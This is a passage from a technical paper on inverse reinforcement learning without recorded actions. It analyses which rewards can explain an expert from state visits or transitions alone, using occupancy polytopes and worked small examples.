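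The robust set is useful only if there is some state-action pair that no expert in the fibre uses. Lazzati and colleagues point out that when actions are recorded, at least one reward always makes the expert optimal, namely the one that assigns 0 to the expert's actions and −1 to all others. A researcher without the actions can instead assign −1 to every pair that no expert in the fibre uses and 0 to the rest, and the true expert is certain to be optimal under this reward. But if every pair is used by some expert in the fibre, this reward is zero everywhere. The robust set then contains only shaping terms, which make every policy optimal.

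The reduction to vertices relies on the return being linear in μ. An entropy bonus for randomness makes the return nonlinear. Every reward then has exactly one optimal policy, which uses all the actions, so two different experts never share a reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give the rewards that explain such an expert as β log π(a|s) plus the shaping terms, where β is the weight of the bonus. If the fibre contains more than one point, the robust set is empty, and computing the enlarged set requires every expert in the fibre that uses all the actions. The enlarged set has dimension |S| plus the dimension of the fibre.

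### When the extra rewards have volume

When actions are missing, the rewards added to the feasible set can fill a solid region or only a thin sheet with no volume. A region has positive volume if it contains a small ball, which means that some reward in it can change slightly in any direction and stay in the region. If a researcher's beliefs about the reward have a probability density, the thin sheet has probability zero.

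Suppose every state has positive probability under the start distribution and the expert is deterministic. Then missing actions enlarge the feasible set of rewards by a positive volume if and only if another deterministic policy has the same observed marginal.

Suppose first that such a policy exists. Its point μ' is a vertex of M, and it differs from μᴱ because every policy visits every state. The cone N(μ') has the full dimension |S||A|. Under any reward in its interior, every action the policy does not use has a positive penalty, so μ' is the only optimal point and the true expert is not optimal. The interior of N(μ') therefore lies in the enlarged set but outside the feasible set.

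If there is no such policy, every vertex of F other than μᴱ corresponds to an expert that randomises in at least one state. Two or more actions must have zero penalty in that state, so the vertex's cone of rewards has dimension less than |S||A|. The union of finitely many such cones has zero volume.

The proof uses full support only to ensure that different deterministic policies have different points in M. Policies that share a point also share a cone, so confusing them would not enlarge the set of possible rewards.

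When the data are ordered transitions, a second deterministic policy has the same transition marginal as the expert's only if its action in each state has the same next-state probabilities as the expert's action. All the extra volume therefore comes from exact duplicates of the expert's actions. If the expert's action in state s has c(s) copies, counting itself, the enlarged set contains one full-dimensional cone for each way of choosing a copy in every state. The number of cones is the product of the c(s), and the cones overlap only on their boundaries. In Yang and colleagues' gridworld, which has 11 equivalent actions per direction, ten cells contribute a factor of 11¹⁰, or about 26 billion.

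With pooled state visits, two deterministic policies can share a marginal even if no actions are duplicates, as the next example shows.

### Four states

From states 1 and 2, the agent can go to state 3 or state 4. States 3 and 4 are absorbing and have one action each. Half the runs start in state 1 and half in state 2, and the discount factor is γ = 0.9. The expert goes from 1 to 3 and from 2 to 4.

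Let p be the probability of going to 3 from state 1, and q the probability of going to 3 from state 2. The agent is in state 1 or state 2 only at the start, so d(1) = d(2) = 0.1 × ½ = 0.05. The flow equation for state 3 is

d(3) = 0.9 (0.05p + 0.05q + d(3))

and its solution is d(3) = 0.45(p + q). State 4 receives the rest, 0.45(2 − p − q). The expert has p = 1 and q = 0, so its state marginal is (0.05, 0.05, 0.45, 0.45). The expert that does the reverse, from 1 to 4 and from 2 to 3, has exactly the same one.

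There are six state-action pairs and four flow equations, so M is two-dimensional. In the coordinates p and q, it is a square whose corners are the four deterministic policies. *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs* (2021) shows more generally that M has the same combinatorial structure as the set of policies if every policy visits every state. A policy that sends both starting states to state 3 never visits state 4, but M still has this structure because state 4 offers no choice. The volume criterion applies for the same reason.

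The state marginal depends only on p + q, so the projection maps the square onto a line segment. The expert's fibre is the diagonal p + q = 1, which runs from the expert's corner to the opposite one.

A reward has six entries, and shaping accounts for four dimensions of them. Substituting p and q into r·μ shows that the return is a constant plus 0.05(px + qy), where

x = r(1→3) − r(1→4) + 9(r(3) − r(4))

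y = r(2→3) − r(2→4) + 9(r(3) − r(4))

The factor 9 is the total discounted weight of the time after the first move, 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + ⋯. The number x is how much better it is to go to state 3 than to state 4 from state 1, y is the same difference from state 2, and the rest of the reward is shaping.

The true expert is optimal if x ≥ 0 and y ≤ 0, so its feasible set is one quadrant of the (x,y) plane. The reverse expert is optimal if x ≤ 0 and y ≥ 0, so its feasible set is the opposite quadrant. These two experts are the vertices of the fibre, so the enlarged set is the union of the two quadrants. The robust set is their intersection, the single point x = y = 0. Here are some rewards of each kind. Any reward entry not listed in the first column is zero.

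| Reward | x | y | Feasible? | Enlarged set? | Robust set? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r(1→3) = 2, r(2→4) = 2 | 2 | −2 | yes | yes | no |
| r(3) = 1, r(2→4) = 20 | 9 | −11 | yes | yes | no |
| r(1→4) = 2, r(2→3) = 2 | −2 | 2 | no | yes | no |
| r(3) = 1 | 9 | 9 | no | no | no |
| r(3) = 1, r(1→4) = 9, r(2→4) = 9 | 0 | 0 | yes | yes | yes |

The state visits exclude every reward under which the agent strictly prefers the same absorbing state from both starting points. These rewards make up half of the plane. Observing the actions would exclude another quarter.

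Every reward in the interior of that quarter, where x < 0 and y > 0, makes the true expert the worst of all policies. The four deterministic policies have returns proportional to 0, x, y and x + y, and the expert's value, x, is the lowest. A learner who plans with such a reward will adopt the policy that is worst under the expert's actual reward. With the first reward in the table, the expert gets a normalised return of 0.2 and this learner gets 0.

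If a reward in the enlarged set has only one optimal occupancy measure, that measure must be in the fibre, so the learner's policy would reproduce the observed marginal exactly and a comparison of state visits would not reveal the mistake. Skalse and colleagues argue that ambiguity about a reward is harmless if all compatible rewards lead to the same outcome in the intended application. Here the ambiguity is harmless if the only aim is to reproduce the state visits, but it is about as harmful as it could be if the aim is to earn the expert's reward.

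Averaging the candidate rewards doesn't help either. The two opposite quadrants are symmetric about the origin, so averaging over any part of the enlarged set that is also symmetric about the origin gives x = y = 0, a reward that makes all policies optimal.

The researcher loses proportionally more information when the expert randomises. Suppose the expert tosses a fair coin in states 1 and 2, so that p = q = ½, which is in the middle of the same diagonal. The researcher would know that x = y = 0 if the expert's actions were recorded, but without that record can only narrow (x, y) down to the same two quadrants as before.

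Observing ordered transitions removes the ambiguity in the example. The true expert has ρ(1,3) = ρ(2,4) = 0.05 and never moves from 1 to 4 or from 2 to 3, while the reverse expert makes only those moves. The next-state distributions of the actions available in each state are linearly independent, so the transition fibre is a single point. The feasible, enlarged and robust sets are therefore the same quadrant.

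### How much depends on the start distribution

The two experts have the same state visits only because equal numbers of runs start in states 1 and 2. If 60% start in state 1, then d(3) = 0.9(0.6p + 0.4q), which is 0.54 for the true expert and 0.36 for the reverse one. The expert's fibre is now the segment from (p,q) = (1,0) to (⅓,1). The second endpoint randomises in state 1, so it is optimal only if x = 0 and y ≥ 0. The enlarged set is therefore the expert's quadrant plus a single half-line, which adds no volume.

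This is typical. If two deterministic policies π and π' have the same state marginal d, subtracting their flow equations gives

(Pπ − Pπ')ᵀ d = 0

Since d is an invertible linear function of ν₀, this is a linear condition on the start distribution. If the two policies have different transition matrices, some start distributions violate it, so those that satisfy it form a set of lower dimension. Because there are only finitely many pairs of deterministic policies, exact duplicates are the only source of extra volume for almost every start distribution, even when the data are pooled visits.

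In practice, near-coincidences can matter as much as exact ones. If 50.1% of the runs start in state 1, the two experts have d(3) = 0.4509 and d(3) = 0.4491. A researcher who samples states independently needs about 76,000 of them to bring the standard error down to that difference. Even with exact data, the far end of the fibre is then an expert that almost always does the reverse of the true one. That expert is very close to optimal, though not exactly optimal, under most rewards in the wrong quadrant. Duplicates aren't sensitive to the starting distribution in this way, because they depend only on the dynamics.

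### Duplicate actions and mixtures

Suppose actions a and b both lead to an absorbing state L, and action c leads to an absorbing state R. Both absorbing states have zero reward, so only the immediate rewards r(a), r(b) and r(c) matter. The expert always moves to L, so it may be taking a, taking b or mixing them. The corners of the fibre are "always a" and "always b".

The enlarged set is not convex. Under the reward (1, −3, 0), the best action is a, which leads to L. Under (−3, 1, 0), the best action is b, which also leads to L, so both rewards are in the set. Their average is (−1, −1, 0), which makes c the best action. No expert that fits the data takes c, so the average is not in the set.

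A reward belongs to the enlarged set here exactly when max(r(a), r(b)) ≥ r(c), meaning that at least one of the two actions that reach L is at least as good as c. The rewards that satisfy this condition do not form a convex set. Fixing the continuation values at zero restricts attention to a flat slice of the enlarged set, and any flat slice of a convex set is convex, so the full enlarged set is not convex either.

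Missing actions affect how a researcher can choose a representative reward. Lazzati and Metelli's reward centroid is an average over feasible rewards, and Kim and colleagues adopt a related idea. When the actions are recorded, the average of compatible rewards is always compatible, because the compatible rewards form a normal cone, which is convex. Without the actions, averaging two compatible rewards can give a reward under which the learner visits a state the expert always avoided.

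Mixtures have a milder effect on a deterministic expert. In the earlier example, the expert can go left, go right or take a random action that is an even mixture of the two. Suppose continuation values are again zero and the expert always takes the random action. If its actions were recorded, we would know that the random action's reward is at least as high as each of the other two. The fibre has one other corner, an expert that goes left half the time and right half the time. That expert is optimal only if left and right have exactly the same reward and the random action's reward is no higher. The missing actions therefore add a two-dimensional sheet of possible rewards to the three-dimensional cone that recorded actions would give.

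The enlarged set is not convex. With rewards listed in the order (left, right, random), (1, 1, 0) is on the sheet and (−2, 0, 0) is in the expert's cone. Their average, (−½, ½, 0), makes right the only optimal action, which contradicts the record.

Whether the researcher can ignore the sheet depends on how plausible an exact tie is. A tie would be very unlikely if the rewards came from a continuous distribution, but unsurprising if the task's designer gave every ordinary movement the same reward and the random action a lower one. The sheet also thickens if the researcher allows for small mistakes, as Kim and colleagues do. Suppose the expert may lose up to ε at this state, and the random action is no better than the better of left and right. An even mixture of left and right then fits whenever the rewards for those two actions differ by at most 2ε.

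If the true expert instead mixes left and right, its feasible set is the sheet, and the missing actions add the full three-dimensional cone of the expert that always takes the random action. Mixtures can therefore add volume when the expert randomises, but not for a deterministic expert observed through its transitions.

### Which action costs become unrecoverable

At a state with dependent rows, the expert can shift its action frequencies by a small multiple of the numbers x(a), for which Σₐ x(a)P(s'|s,a) = 0, without changing where it goes. Such a shift alters the return only through the immediate rewards, in proportion to

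Σₐ x(a) r(s,a)

For two duplicates, this is the difference r(s,a) − r(s,b). For the random action, it is the reward of that action minus the average of the rewards for left and right. A state has |A(s)| − rank_s independent differences like these, one for each dimension of the local fibre. Shaping can't change any of them, because the numbers x(a) sum to zero, which cancels v(s), and they also cancel the expected value of v at the next state. These differences are therefore a real part of what the expert cares about, and a record with actions can contain evidence about them.

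A researcher who sees a deterministic expert take action a can infer that a is at least as good as its duplicate b. Without the actions, the researcher can't tell which is better, because swapping the rewards of a and b turns any reward in the enlarged set into another reward in the set. Only the better of the two has to compete with the actions that lead elsewhere, and the other can be worse by any amount. In Yang and colleagues' gridworld, the state trajectories would fit just as well if a different copy of the action had the lowest penalty.

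For mixtures, a deterministic expert provides more evidence. If it takes the random action, then either that action is at least as good as the average of left and right, or left and right are tied. A researcher who assumes there are no ties can still learn the sign of this cost.

The contrast between the two kinds of record is sharpest with an entropy bonus. Duplicates have the same continuation value, so the formula from Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour gives

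r(s,a) − r(s,b) = β log(π(a|s) / π(b|s))

If β = 1 and the expert takes a four times as often as b, the reward for a exceeds the reward for b by log 4, or about 1.39. A researcher who observes the actions can recover this difference exactly. A researcher who observes only the states can recover just the sum π(a|s) + π(b|s), which can be split in any ratio, so the difference could be any real number.

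An exactly optimal expert that uses every action in every state gives another way to count the loss. With its actions recorded, it leaves only the |S| dimensions of shaping. Each corner of the transition fibre uses at most rank_s actions in state s, and every unused action has a free penalty. Without the actions, the enlarged set therefore has dimension at least

|S| + Σₛ (|A(s)| − rank_s)

so each dimension lost from the record of behaviour adds at least one dimension to the set of rewards.

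Pooled state visits can also hide costs that connect different states. In the four-state example, replacing the true expert with the reverse one changes the return in proportion to y − x, which is

r(1→4) − r(1→3) + r(2→3) − r(2→4)

The rewards of the absorbing states cancel because both experts spend the same amount of time in each. This leaves a comparison between two ways of pairing starting points with destinations, and we can't tell from the visits which pairing earns more reward. We can tell from ordered transitions, but they don't help us compare duplicate actions.

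## Rewards that depend only on the state

The quantities that a record without actions hides all depend on differences between the rewards of actions. At a state s with dependent rows, the hidden quantity is Σₐ x(a) r(s,a), where the numbers x(a) sum to zero. If every action in s earns the same reward r(s), this quantity is zero. In the four-state example, the difference in reward between the two pairings of starting points and destinations is zero for the same reason. These cases suggest that missing actions do no harm if the reward depends only on the state. A short duality argument shows that this is true, but the result is only as reliable as the assumption about the reward.

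### Projecting the behaviour slices the reward cone

Let L be any linear map from occupancy measures to observed quantities, such as the map that sends μ to its state marginal d. A reward f on the observed quantities gives the return f·(Lμ). The transpose Lᵀ turns f into an ordinary reward on state-action pairs with the same return:

(Lᵀf)·μ = f·(Lμ)

For the state marginal, (Lᵀf)(s,a) = f(s), so Lᵀ simply gives every action in s the reward f(s).

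Let LM be the image of the occupancy polytope under L. By definition, f is in the normal cone of LM at Lμ if f·(Lμ) ≥ f·(Lν) for every ν in M. The identity above turns this into (Lᵀf)·μ ≥ (Lᵀf)·ν for every ν in M, which means that Lᵀf is in N(μ). Therefore

normal cone of LM at Lμ = { f : Lᵀf ∈ N(μ) }

The rewards of the form Lᵀf are a linear subspace of the space of all rewards. Projecting the behaviour with L therefore has the same effect as intersecting the expert's normal cone with this subspace. Metelli and colleagues define the state-only feasible set in this way, as the intersection of the full feasible set with the rewards that are the same for all actions in a state.

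The left-hand side of the equation depends on μ only through Lμ, so the slice is the same for every expert in the fibre. The feasible, enlarged and robust sets can differ greatly, but they all contain the same state rewards. A researcher who assumes that the reward depends only on the state therefore learns as much from the state marginal as from a full record of states and actions. Observing ordered transitions adds no information, as long as the researcher knows d exactly. The slice is a normal cone, so it is convex, unlike many enlarged sets.

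### The polytope of state marginals

The set D of all achievable state marginals is a polytope because it is the image of M under a linear map. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves the corresponding result for invariant distributions, which describe an agent's long-run behaviour without discounting. The proof expresses a state-action distribution as a weighted average of vertices and then sums over the actions, which leaves the weights unchanged.

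Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, study D to understand agents that practise skills before they receive a reward. They give two facts: for every state reward, some optimal policy has its marginal at a vertex of D, and every vertex is optimal for some state reward. The normal cones at the vertices of D therefore cover the whole space of state rewards.

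Each vertex of D is the marginal of some deterministic policy, but Eysenbach and colleagues note that other deterministic policies may not lie at vertices. Although every deterministic policy is at a vertex of M, its marginal can lie in the interior of D after the projection, where no state reward makes it uniquely optimal.

### Inequalities for state rewards

When the expert visits every state, the inequalities of Ng and Russell describe the slice explicitly. For an expert with any policy π, they require that, for every action a,

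(P_π − Pₐ)(I − γP_π)⁻¹ r ≥ 0

in every entry. Batra (2026), in *From Optimal Actions to World Models*, proves this condition for any deterministic policy and traces regions of this kind back to a 1966 paper by Smallwood. The vector (I − γP_π)⁻¹r contains the discounted return of π from each state.

The same inequalities work for an expert that randomises. In each state, the row of P_π is then a weighted average of the rows for the actions the expert uses. The inequalities require this average to be at least as good as each of those rows, which is possible only if the actions are all equally good.

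A researcher with ordered transitions can read P_π from the data. Pooled state visits don't determine P_π, but a researcher who has only those can still use the formula with any policy that has the observed marginal, because the slice is the same for every expert in the fibre.

We can check this with the two states X and Y, where "always stay" and "always switch" have the same marginal. For "always stay", the inequality at X requires the return from X to be at least the return from Y, and the inequality at Y requires it to be at most the return from Y. For "always switch", both inequalities are reversed. In both cases the two returns must be equal, which happens only if r(X) = r(Y). The two policies therefore give the same set of state rewards, even though they take different actions in both states.

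### Two states with opposite preferences

Batra gives an example with states 0 and 1 and actions a and b. The table lists the probability of moving to state 1.

| Current state | Action a | Action b |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

From either state, b is more likely than a to lead to state 1. Whichever state has the higher optimal value therefore determines the best action in both states. Batra shows that the state with the higher reward also has the higher value. If b is optimal in both states, the difference between the values is

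v(1) − v(0) = (r(1) − r(0)) / (1 − γ(0.5 − 0.6))

and the denominator is positive. If a is optimal in both states, 0.3 − 0.2 replaces 0.5 − 0.6, and the denominator is still positive. So b is the only optimal action in both states if r(1) > r(0), a is the only optimal action in both if r(1) < r(0), and every action is optimal if the rewards are equal.

The state marginals lead to the same conclusion without using value functions. Suppose γ = 0.9 and half the runs start in each state. Let p₀ and p₁ be the probabilities of moving to state 1 from states 0 and 1 under a given policy. The flow equation for state 1 is

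d(1) = 0.05 + 0.9 [(1 − d(1)) p₀ + d(1) p₁]

and its solution is

d(1) = (0.05 + 0.9p₀) / (1 − 0.9(p₁ − p₀))

The next table gives the result for the four deterministic policies. The policy "ab" takes a in state 0 and b in state 1.

| Policy | d(1) | State rewards that explain it |
|---|---|---|
| aa | 0.253 | r(1) ≤ r(0) |
| ab | 0.315 | r(1) = r(0) |
| ba | 0.465 | r(1) = r(0) |
| bb | 0.541 | r(1) ≥ r(0) |

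D is a line segment, because d(0) = 1 − d(1). *RICE* (2024), a paper on training bottlenecks in reinforcement learning, also describes the achievable marginals in the general two-state case as a segment of the line from (0,1) to (1,0), with an optimal policy at one of its ends. Here the ends are aa and bb. A state reward with r(1) > r(0) increases steadily from aa to bb, so it is largest at bb, and one with r(1) < r(0) is largest at aa. The policies ab and ba lie inside the segment, so a reward can be largest there only if it is constant.

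The explicit inequalities confirm this for ab. In state 0, a must be at least as good as b, so v(1) ≤ v(0). In state 1, b must be at least as good as a, so v(1) ≥ v(0). Together these give v(0) = v(1), so the two rewards must also be equal.

If rewards may depend on actions, ab is no harder to explain than the other policies. A reward of 1 for taking a in state 0 or b in state 1, and 0 otherwise, makes ab the only optimal policy. M is a quadrilateral with the four policies at its corners, and each corner has a four-dimensional cone of rewards. The state rewards form a plane in the four-dimensional space of rewards. This plane intersects the cones of aa and bb in half-planes, but it meets the cones of ab and ba only in the line of constant rewards.

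Batra compares the dynamics in this example with a second set, in which a leads to state 1 with probability 0.4 from state 0 and 0.2 from state 1, and b does so with probability 0.5 from both. Every state reward has the same optimal actions under both sets, so a researcher who sees the actions could assume the wrong set and still find the right state rewards. Without the actions, the researcher has to compare d(1) with the range that the assumed dynamics allow. With the same γ and start distribution, the second set allows a range from about 0.347 to 0.5, which contains neither 0.253 nor 0.541. If the expert takes aa or bb under the first set, a researcher who assumes the second set would find that no policy could produce the observed d(1). Knowing the dynamics can therefore matter more when the actions are missing, even if the reward depends only on the state.

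### When a non-trivial state reward exists

We call a state reward trivial if it gives every policy the same return. Constant rewards are always trivial, and some processes have other trivial rewards. In the four-state example, a bonus for being in state 1 is trivial because every policy visits that state equally often. Trivial state rewards are the shaping terms that do not depend on the action. Following Batra, we can test whether a state reward is trivial by computing its value function under one policy and checking that, in each state, every action gives the same expected value of the next state.

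A non-trivial state reward explains the expert exactly when the expert's marginal lies on the relative boundary of D. We say "relative" because the entries of d sum to one, so D lies in a hyperplane and has no interior in the space of all state vectors.

Suppose first that d is in the relative interior, and let d' be any other marginal in D. We can move a small distance from d directly away from d' without leaving D. If f is largest at d, moving away from d' can't increase f, and neither can moving towards it. Since f is linear, it must have the same value at d and d'. This holds for every d' in D, so f is trivial.

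If d is on the relative boundary, it lies on a face of D that is smaller than D. Every such face is the set of points in D where some linear function reaches its maximum. That function is a state reward under which the expert is optimal and some other policy is not.

The marginal d is in the relative interior of D if and only if some policy that uses every action in every state has the marginal d. This is because a linear map sends the relative interior of a polytope onto the relative interior of its image. Every state is reachable, so the relative interior of M consists of the occupancy measures with all entries positive. In Batra's example, one such policy takes action a 84% of the time in state 0 and 70% of the time in state 1, and its marginal is almost the same as that of ab. Adjusting these probabilities slightly makes the match exact.

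The robust set is informative, meaning that it contains more than shaping terms, exactly when no expert in the fibre uses every state-action pair. For pooled state visits, this happens exactly when a non-trivial state reward explains the data.

The position of d in D also determines the dimension of the set of compatible state rewards. If d is a vertex, the set is a cone of full dimension |S|. If d lies inside a larger face, a compatible reward must give the same return to every marginal on that face, so the cone has a lower dimension. If the expert's state reward is drawn from a continuous distribution, d is almost certainly a vertex, because ties between vertices have probability zero. A marginal anywhere else suggests that the expert is indifferent between several policies or that one of the assumptions is wrong. If d is estimated, however, a small error can also move it off the boundary.

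### The maximum-likelihood counterpart

A method that does not assume exact optimality can also do without the expert's actions. In *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022) model the expert as maximising the reward plus an entropy bonus, and look for the reward that makes the expert's actions most likely. They show that if the reward depends only on the state, this problem is equivalent to one that needs only the visited states, even though the likelihood is built from log π(a|s).

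Zeng, Hong and Garcia (2024), in *Structural Estimation of Markov Decision Processes in High-Dimensional State Space*, give a calculation that explains why. With an entropy bonus of weight one, the best policy satisfies

log π(a|s) = r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s'|s,a)V(s') − V(s)

where V(s) is the largest expected discounted sum of reward and entropy from s. Add these terms along the expert's trajectory with their discount weights and take the expectation. The values of V cancel in pairs, as in potential shaping, and only the first one is left:

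expected log-likelihood = r·μᴱ / (1−γ) − Σ ν₀(s)V(s)

The expert's behaviour appears only in the first term. For a state reward, r·μᴱ equals r·d, so any given state reward has the same likelihood for two experts with the same state marginal. The derivative of the likelihood with respect to r(s) is the difference between the expert's visits to s and the fitted policy's, divided by 1−γ. A method that follows this gradient therefore doesn't need the expert's actions.

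In the 2022 paper, Zeng and colleagues also prove that, for rewards that are linear in a set of features, maximum likelihood is the dual of finding the highest-entropy policy that matches the expert's expected features. If each state has its own free reward, matching the features means matching the state marginal. The fitted policy is therefore the highest-entropy policy in the fibre, which may be very different from the expert's actual policy.

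For the ab expert, exact optimality allows only constant state rewards. Maximum likelihood instead gives state 0 a reward about 4.4 higher than state 1, because the expert visits state 1 less often than an agent that chooses its actions at random, which has d(1) = 0.41. The fitted policy, which is the one mentioned above with probabilities of 84% and 70%, reproduces the expert's state visits. But it usually takes action a in state 1, where the expert always takes b.

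When the expert's marginal lies on the relative boundary, no finite state reward maximises the likelihood. A policy that is optimal with an entropy bonus uses every action, so its marginal lies in the relative interior and can't equal the expert's. Scaling up a compatible non-trivial reward keeps increasing the likelihood, because the entropy bonus matters less and less. The size of the reward therefore isn't informative, though its direction can be.

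### If the true reward includes action costs

Suppose the true reward in Batra's example is 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0, minus c each time the expert takes action b. Action b gives the expert a better chance of reaching state 1, so the optimal policy depends on c. The table assumes γ = 0.9 and a uniform start, as before.

| Cost of b | Optimal policy | d(1) | State rewards that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
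| less than 0.165 | bb | 0.541 | r(1) ≥ r(0) |
| between 0.165 and 0.396 | ba | 0.465 | r(1) = r(0) |
| more than 0.396 | aa | 0.253 | r(1) ≤ r(0) |

We can find the thresholds by comparing the cost of b with the benefit of a better chance of reaching state 1. If the expert always takes a, state 1 is worth 1/0.91 more than state 0. In state 0, b raises the chance of reaching state 1 by 0.4, which is worth 0.9 × 0.4 / 0.91 ≈ 0.396. In state 1, b raises it by only 0.2, so as the cost increases, the expert gives up b there first, once the cost exceeds 0.9 × 0.2 / 1.09 ≈ 0.165.

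When the penalty for b is small, the researcher correctly infers which state the expert prefers. When the penalty is intermediate, only constant state rewards fit. When it is large, every non-trivial reward in the slice reverses the expert's preference between the states.

A large penalty on b is the most dangerous case because the marginal is a vertex of D and a non-trivial state reward fits perfectly, so the researcher sees no sign of a problem in the data. At intermediate penalties, the marginal is in the relative interior, which rules out every non-trivial state reward if the dynamics are right and the expert is exactly optimal. State visits can therefore refute the assumption that the expert is pursuing a non-trivial state reward, but they can't confirm it. Recording actions would help only if the researcher allowed the reward to depend on them, because the slice of state rewards would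 stay the same, while penalties on actions could explain the expert's choices.

The reversed reward does no harm as long as the process and action costs stay the same. A learner who prefers state 0 adopts aa, which is also optimal under the true reward. But if b no longer has a cost, bb has a normalised return of 0.541 under the true reward, while the learner continues with aa and gets 0.253. Duplicate actions can cause harm even in the same process, because a state reward doesn't distinguish between actions that have the same transitions but different costs.

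Eysenbach and colleagues point out that a state reward can represent action costs if the state includes the previous action. This is useful for planning, but it doesn't solve the problem here, because the previous action would be a part of the state that the record lacks.

Zeng and colleagues favour state rewards because they expect them to transfer better. They argue that a reward estimated on states alone is less sensitive to the dynamics under which the expert acted. They tested this with simulated ant robots by learning a reward from an expert in one version and using it to train a disabled version with different dynamics. Training with their state-only reward scored about 188, compared with 320 for the true reward and 156 for the next best method. This supports state rewards as a practical choice, although the score was still about two-fifths lower than with the true reward.

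They also compared state-only and state-action rewards on five simulated robots without changing the dynamics. With one expert trajectory, the state-only version scored higher on two robots and lower on three. With five trajectories, the state-action version in the 2024 paper by Zeng and colleagues scored higher on all five robots, by about 3% to 8%. Restricting the reward to states did little harm to performance in these tasks. But the scores measure how well the learner performs in the expert's own environment, where even a state reward with the wrong sign can produce the right behaviour.

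## Rewards that depend on the transition

In the process with states X and Y, an expert that switches at every step has the same state visits as one that always stays, so only constant state rewards explain either of them. A reward of 1 for each switch makes "always switch" the only optimal policy. This reward depends on both the state the agent leaves and the state it enters, so it is not a state reward.

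### What each form of reward is worth to the agent

An agent that picks an action doesn't yet know which state will come next. If its reward depends on the next state, it has to plan with the average over the possible next states:

R(s,a) = Σ P(s'|s,a) r(s,a,s')

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use the same average to turn a reward with three arguments into one with two. Batra points out that the average depends on P, so the same transition reward can become different state-action rewards in different processes.

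The table compares four forms of reward. The last column gives the least detailed record that determines which rewards of that form fit the expert, assuming the researcher knows P.

| Reward | Average for taking a in s | Record needed |
|---|---|---|
| r(s) | r(s) | state visits |
| r(s') | Σ P(s'∣s,a) r(s') | state visits |
| r(s,s') | Σ P(s'∣s,a) r(s,s') | ordered transitions |
| r(s,a,s') | Σ P(s'∣s,a) r(s,a,s') | states and actions |

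The normalised return is Σ ρ(s,s') r(s,s'), so the entry for r(s,s') follows from the duality between projections and slices. Experts with the same transition marginal therefore have the same compatible rewards r(s,s'), and recording their actions would not rule out any more of these rewards.

Skalse and colleagues note that the choice among these forms usually matters little when someone designs a task, because extra states can store whatever the reward depends on. For example, r(s,s') becomes a state reward if each state also includes the previous state. But they warn that a researcher who learns from data may have no record of the extra states. Ordered transitions include the previous state, so the extra states for r(s,s') can be recovered from them. For r(s,a,s'), the extra states would have to include the missing actions.

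### Rewards for the next state add nothing

A reward f(s') for entering a state seems to depend on the action, since different actions lead to different states. But it is equivalent to the state reward f(s)/γ. Let Φ = f/γ. Then

f(s') − f(s)/γ = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

which is potential shaping, so both rewards have the same optimal policies. The agent collects f for every state after the first, and it collects each one a step earlier than it would under a state reward, which accounts for the factor 1/γ. The two returns differ only by the reward for the first state, which the agent can't influence.

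Dividing a reward by a positive number doesn't change which policies are optimal either, so the same functions f explain an expert whether the agent receives f on leaving a state or on entering it. By the same argument, any sum u(s) + w(s') is equivalent to the state reward u(s) + w(s)/γ. A transition reward can explain more than a state reward only if it assigns the same destination different values depending on where the agent comes from.

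### What r(s,s') can express

At each state s, the averages R(s,a) are the matrix of transition probabilities, with one row per action, multiplied by the vector of rewards r(s,s') for moves out of s. If the rows are linearly independent, some choice of these rewards produces any given set of averages. So r(s,s') can express every state-action reward if and only if the rows are linearly independent at every state. This is also the condition for transitions to determine the action frequencies.

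Batra's two-state example meets this condition. No non-constant state reward explains the policy ab, which takes a in state 0 and b in state 1. By the equivalence above, no non-constant next-state reward does either. But consider the transition reward

r(0,0) = 1.5, r(0,1) = −1, r(1,0) = −1.5, r(1,1) = 3.5

In state 0, action a stays with probability 0.8 and b with probability 0.4, so their average rewards are 1 and 0. In state 1, a moves to state 0 with probability 0.7 and b with probability 0.5, so their average rewards are 0 and 1. The agent earns 1 on average for each action that ab takes and 0 for every other action, so ab is the only optimal policy.

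If the rows at s are dependent, they cancel out when added with suitable weights x(a), and the average rewards must then cancel out with the same weights:

Σₐ x(a) R(s,a) = 0

There are |A(s)| − rank_s independent constraints of this kind and no others, because the average rewards at s form a space of dimension rank_s. Duplicate actions must have the same average reward, and the average reward of an action that is a mixture of others must be the same mixture of their average rewards.

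These constrained quantities are the action penalties that a researcher cannot infer from transitions. Assuming a reward r(s,s') sets them all to zero, which can lead to wrong conclusions. In the earlier example with left, right and a random action, suppose the expert always takes the random action because it has the smallest penalty. Under any reward r(s,s'), the value of the random action is the average of the values of left and right, counting future rewards, so it can be optimal only if left and right are equally good. The researcher will conclude that the expert doesn't care which way it goes, even if it prefers one direction, but not enough to accept the larger penalty.

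### Redistribution among successors

Dependent rows limit what r(s,s') can express. Separately, when a state has more possible successors than independent rows, different transition rewards can have the same average under every action.

Suppose actions a and b each lead from a state s to one of three absorbing states, where the agent earns nothing more. The table gives the probability of reaching each absorbing state under each action, and two possible rewards, g and h, for the move out of s.

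| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability under a | ½ | ¼ | ¼ |
| Probability under b | ¼ | ¼ | ½ |
| Reward g | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward h | 2 | 6 | −2 |

Under g, action a is worth ½ × 4 = 2 and b is worth ¼ × 4 = 1. Under h, a is worth 1 + 1.5 − 0.5 = 2 and b is worth 0.5 + 1.5 − 1 = 1. An agent with reward g wants to reach X, while one with reward h would much rather reach Y. They behave identically because both actions have the same chance of reaching Y, so neither agent can act on how much it values Y.

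Skalse and colleagues call a change like the one from g to h "S'-redistribution", which they define as any change to the reward that preserves its expected value for every state and action. This includes arbitrary changes to the rewards for impossible transitions. They prove that even the exact value of every action under a known policy determines the reward only up to S'-redistribution. More precise data about the expert's choices in the same process therefore can't separate g from h.

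Other kinds of data can identify rewards that depend on the transition. Skalse and colleagues also study people who compare short pieces of trajectories and make mistakes at a rate that depends on the difference in return. Unlimited comparisons of this kind determine the reward of every possible transition. A person who compares moving to X with moving to Y gives direct evidence about the rewards of individual outcomes, which an agent choosing between actions a and b never does.

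### Counting what remains undetermined

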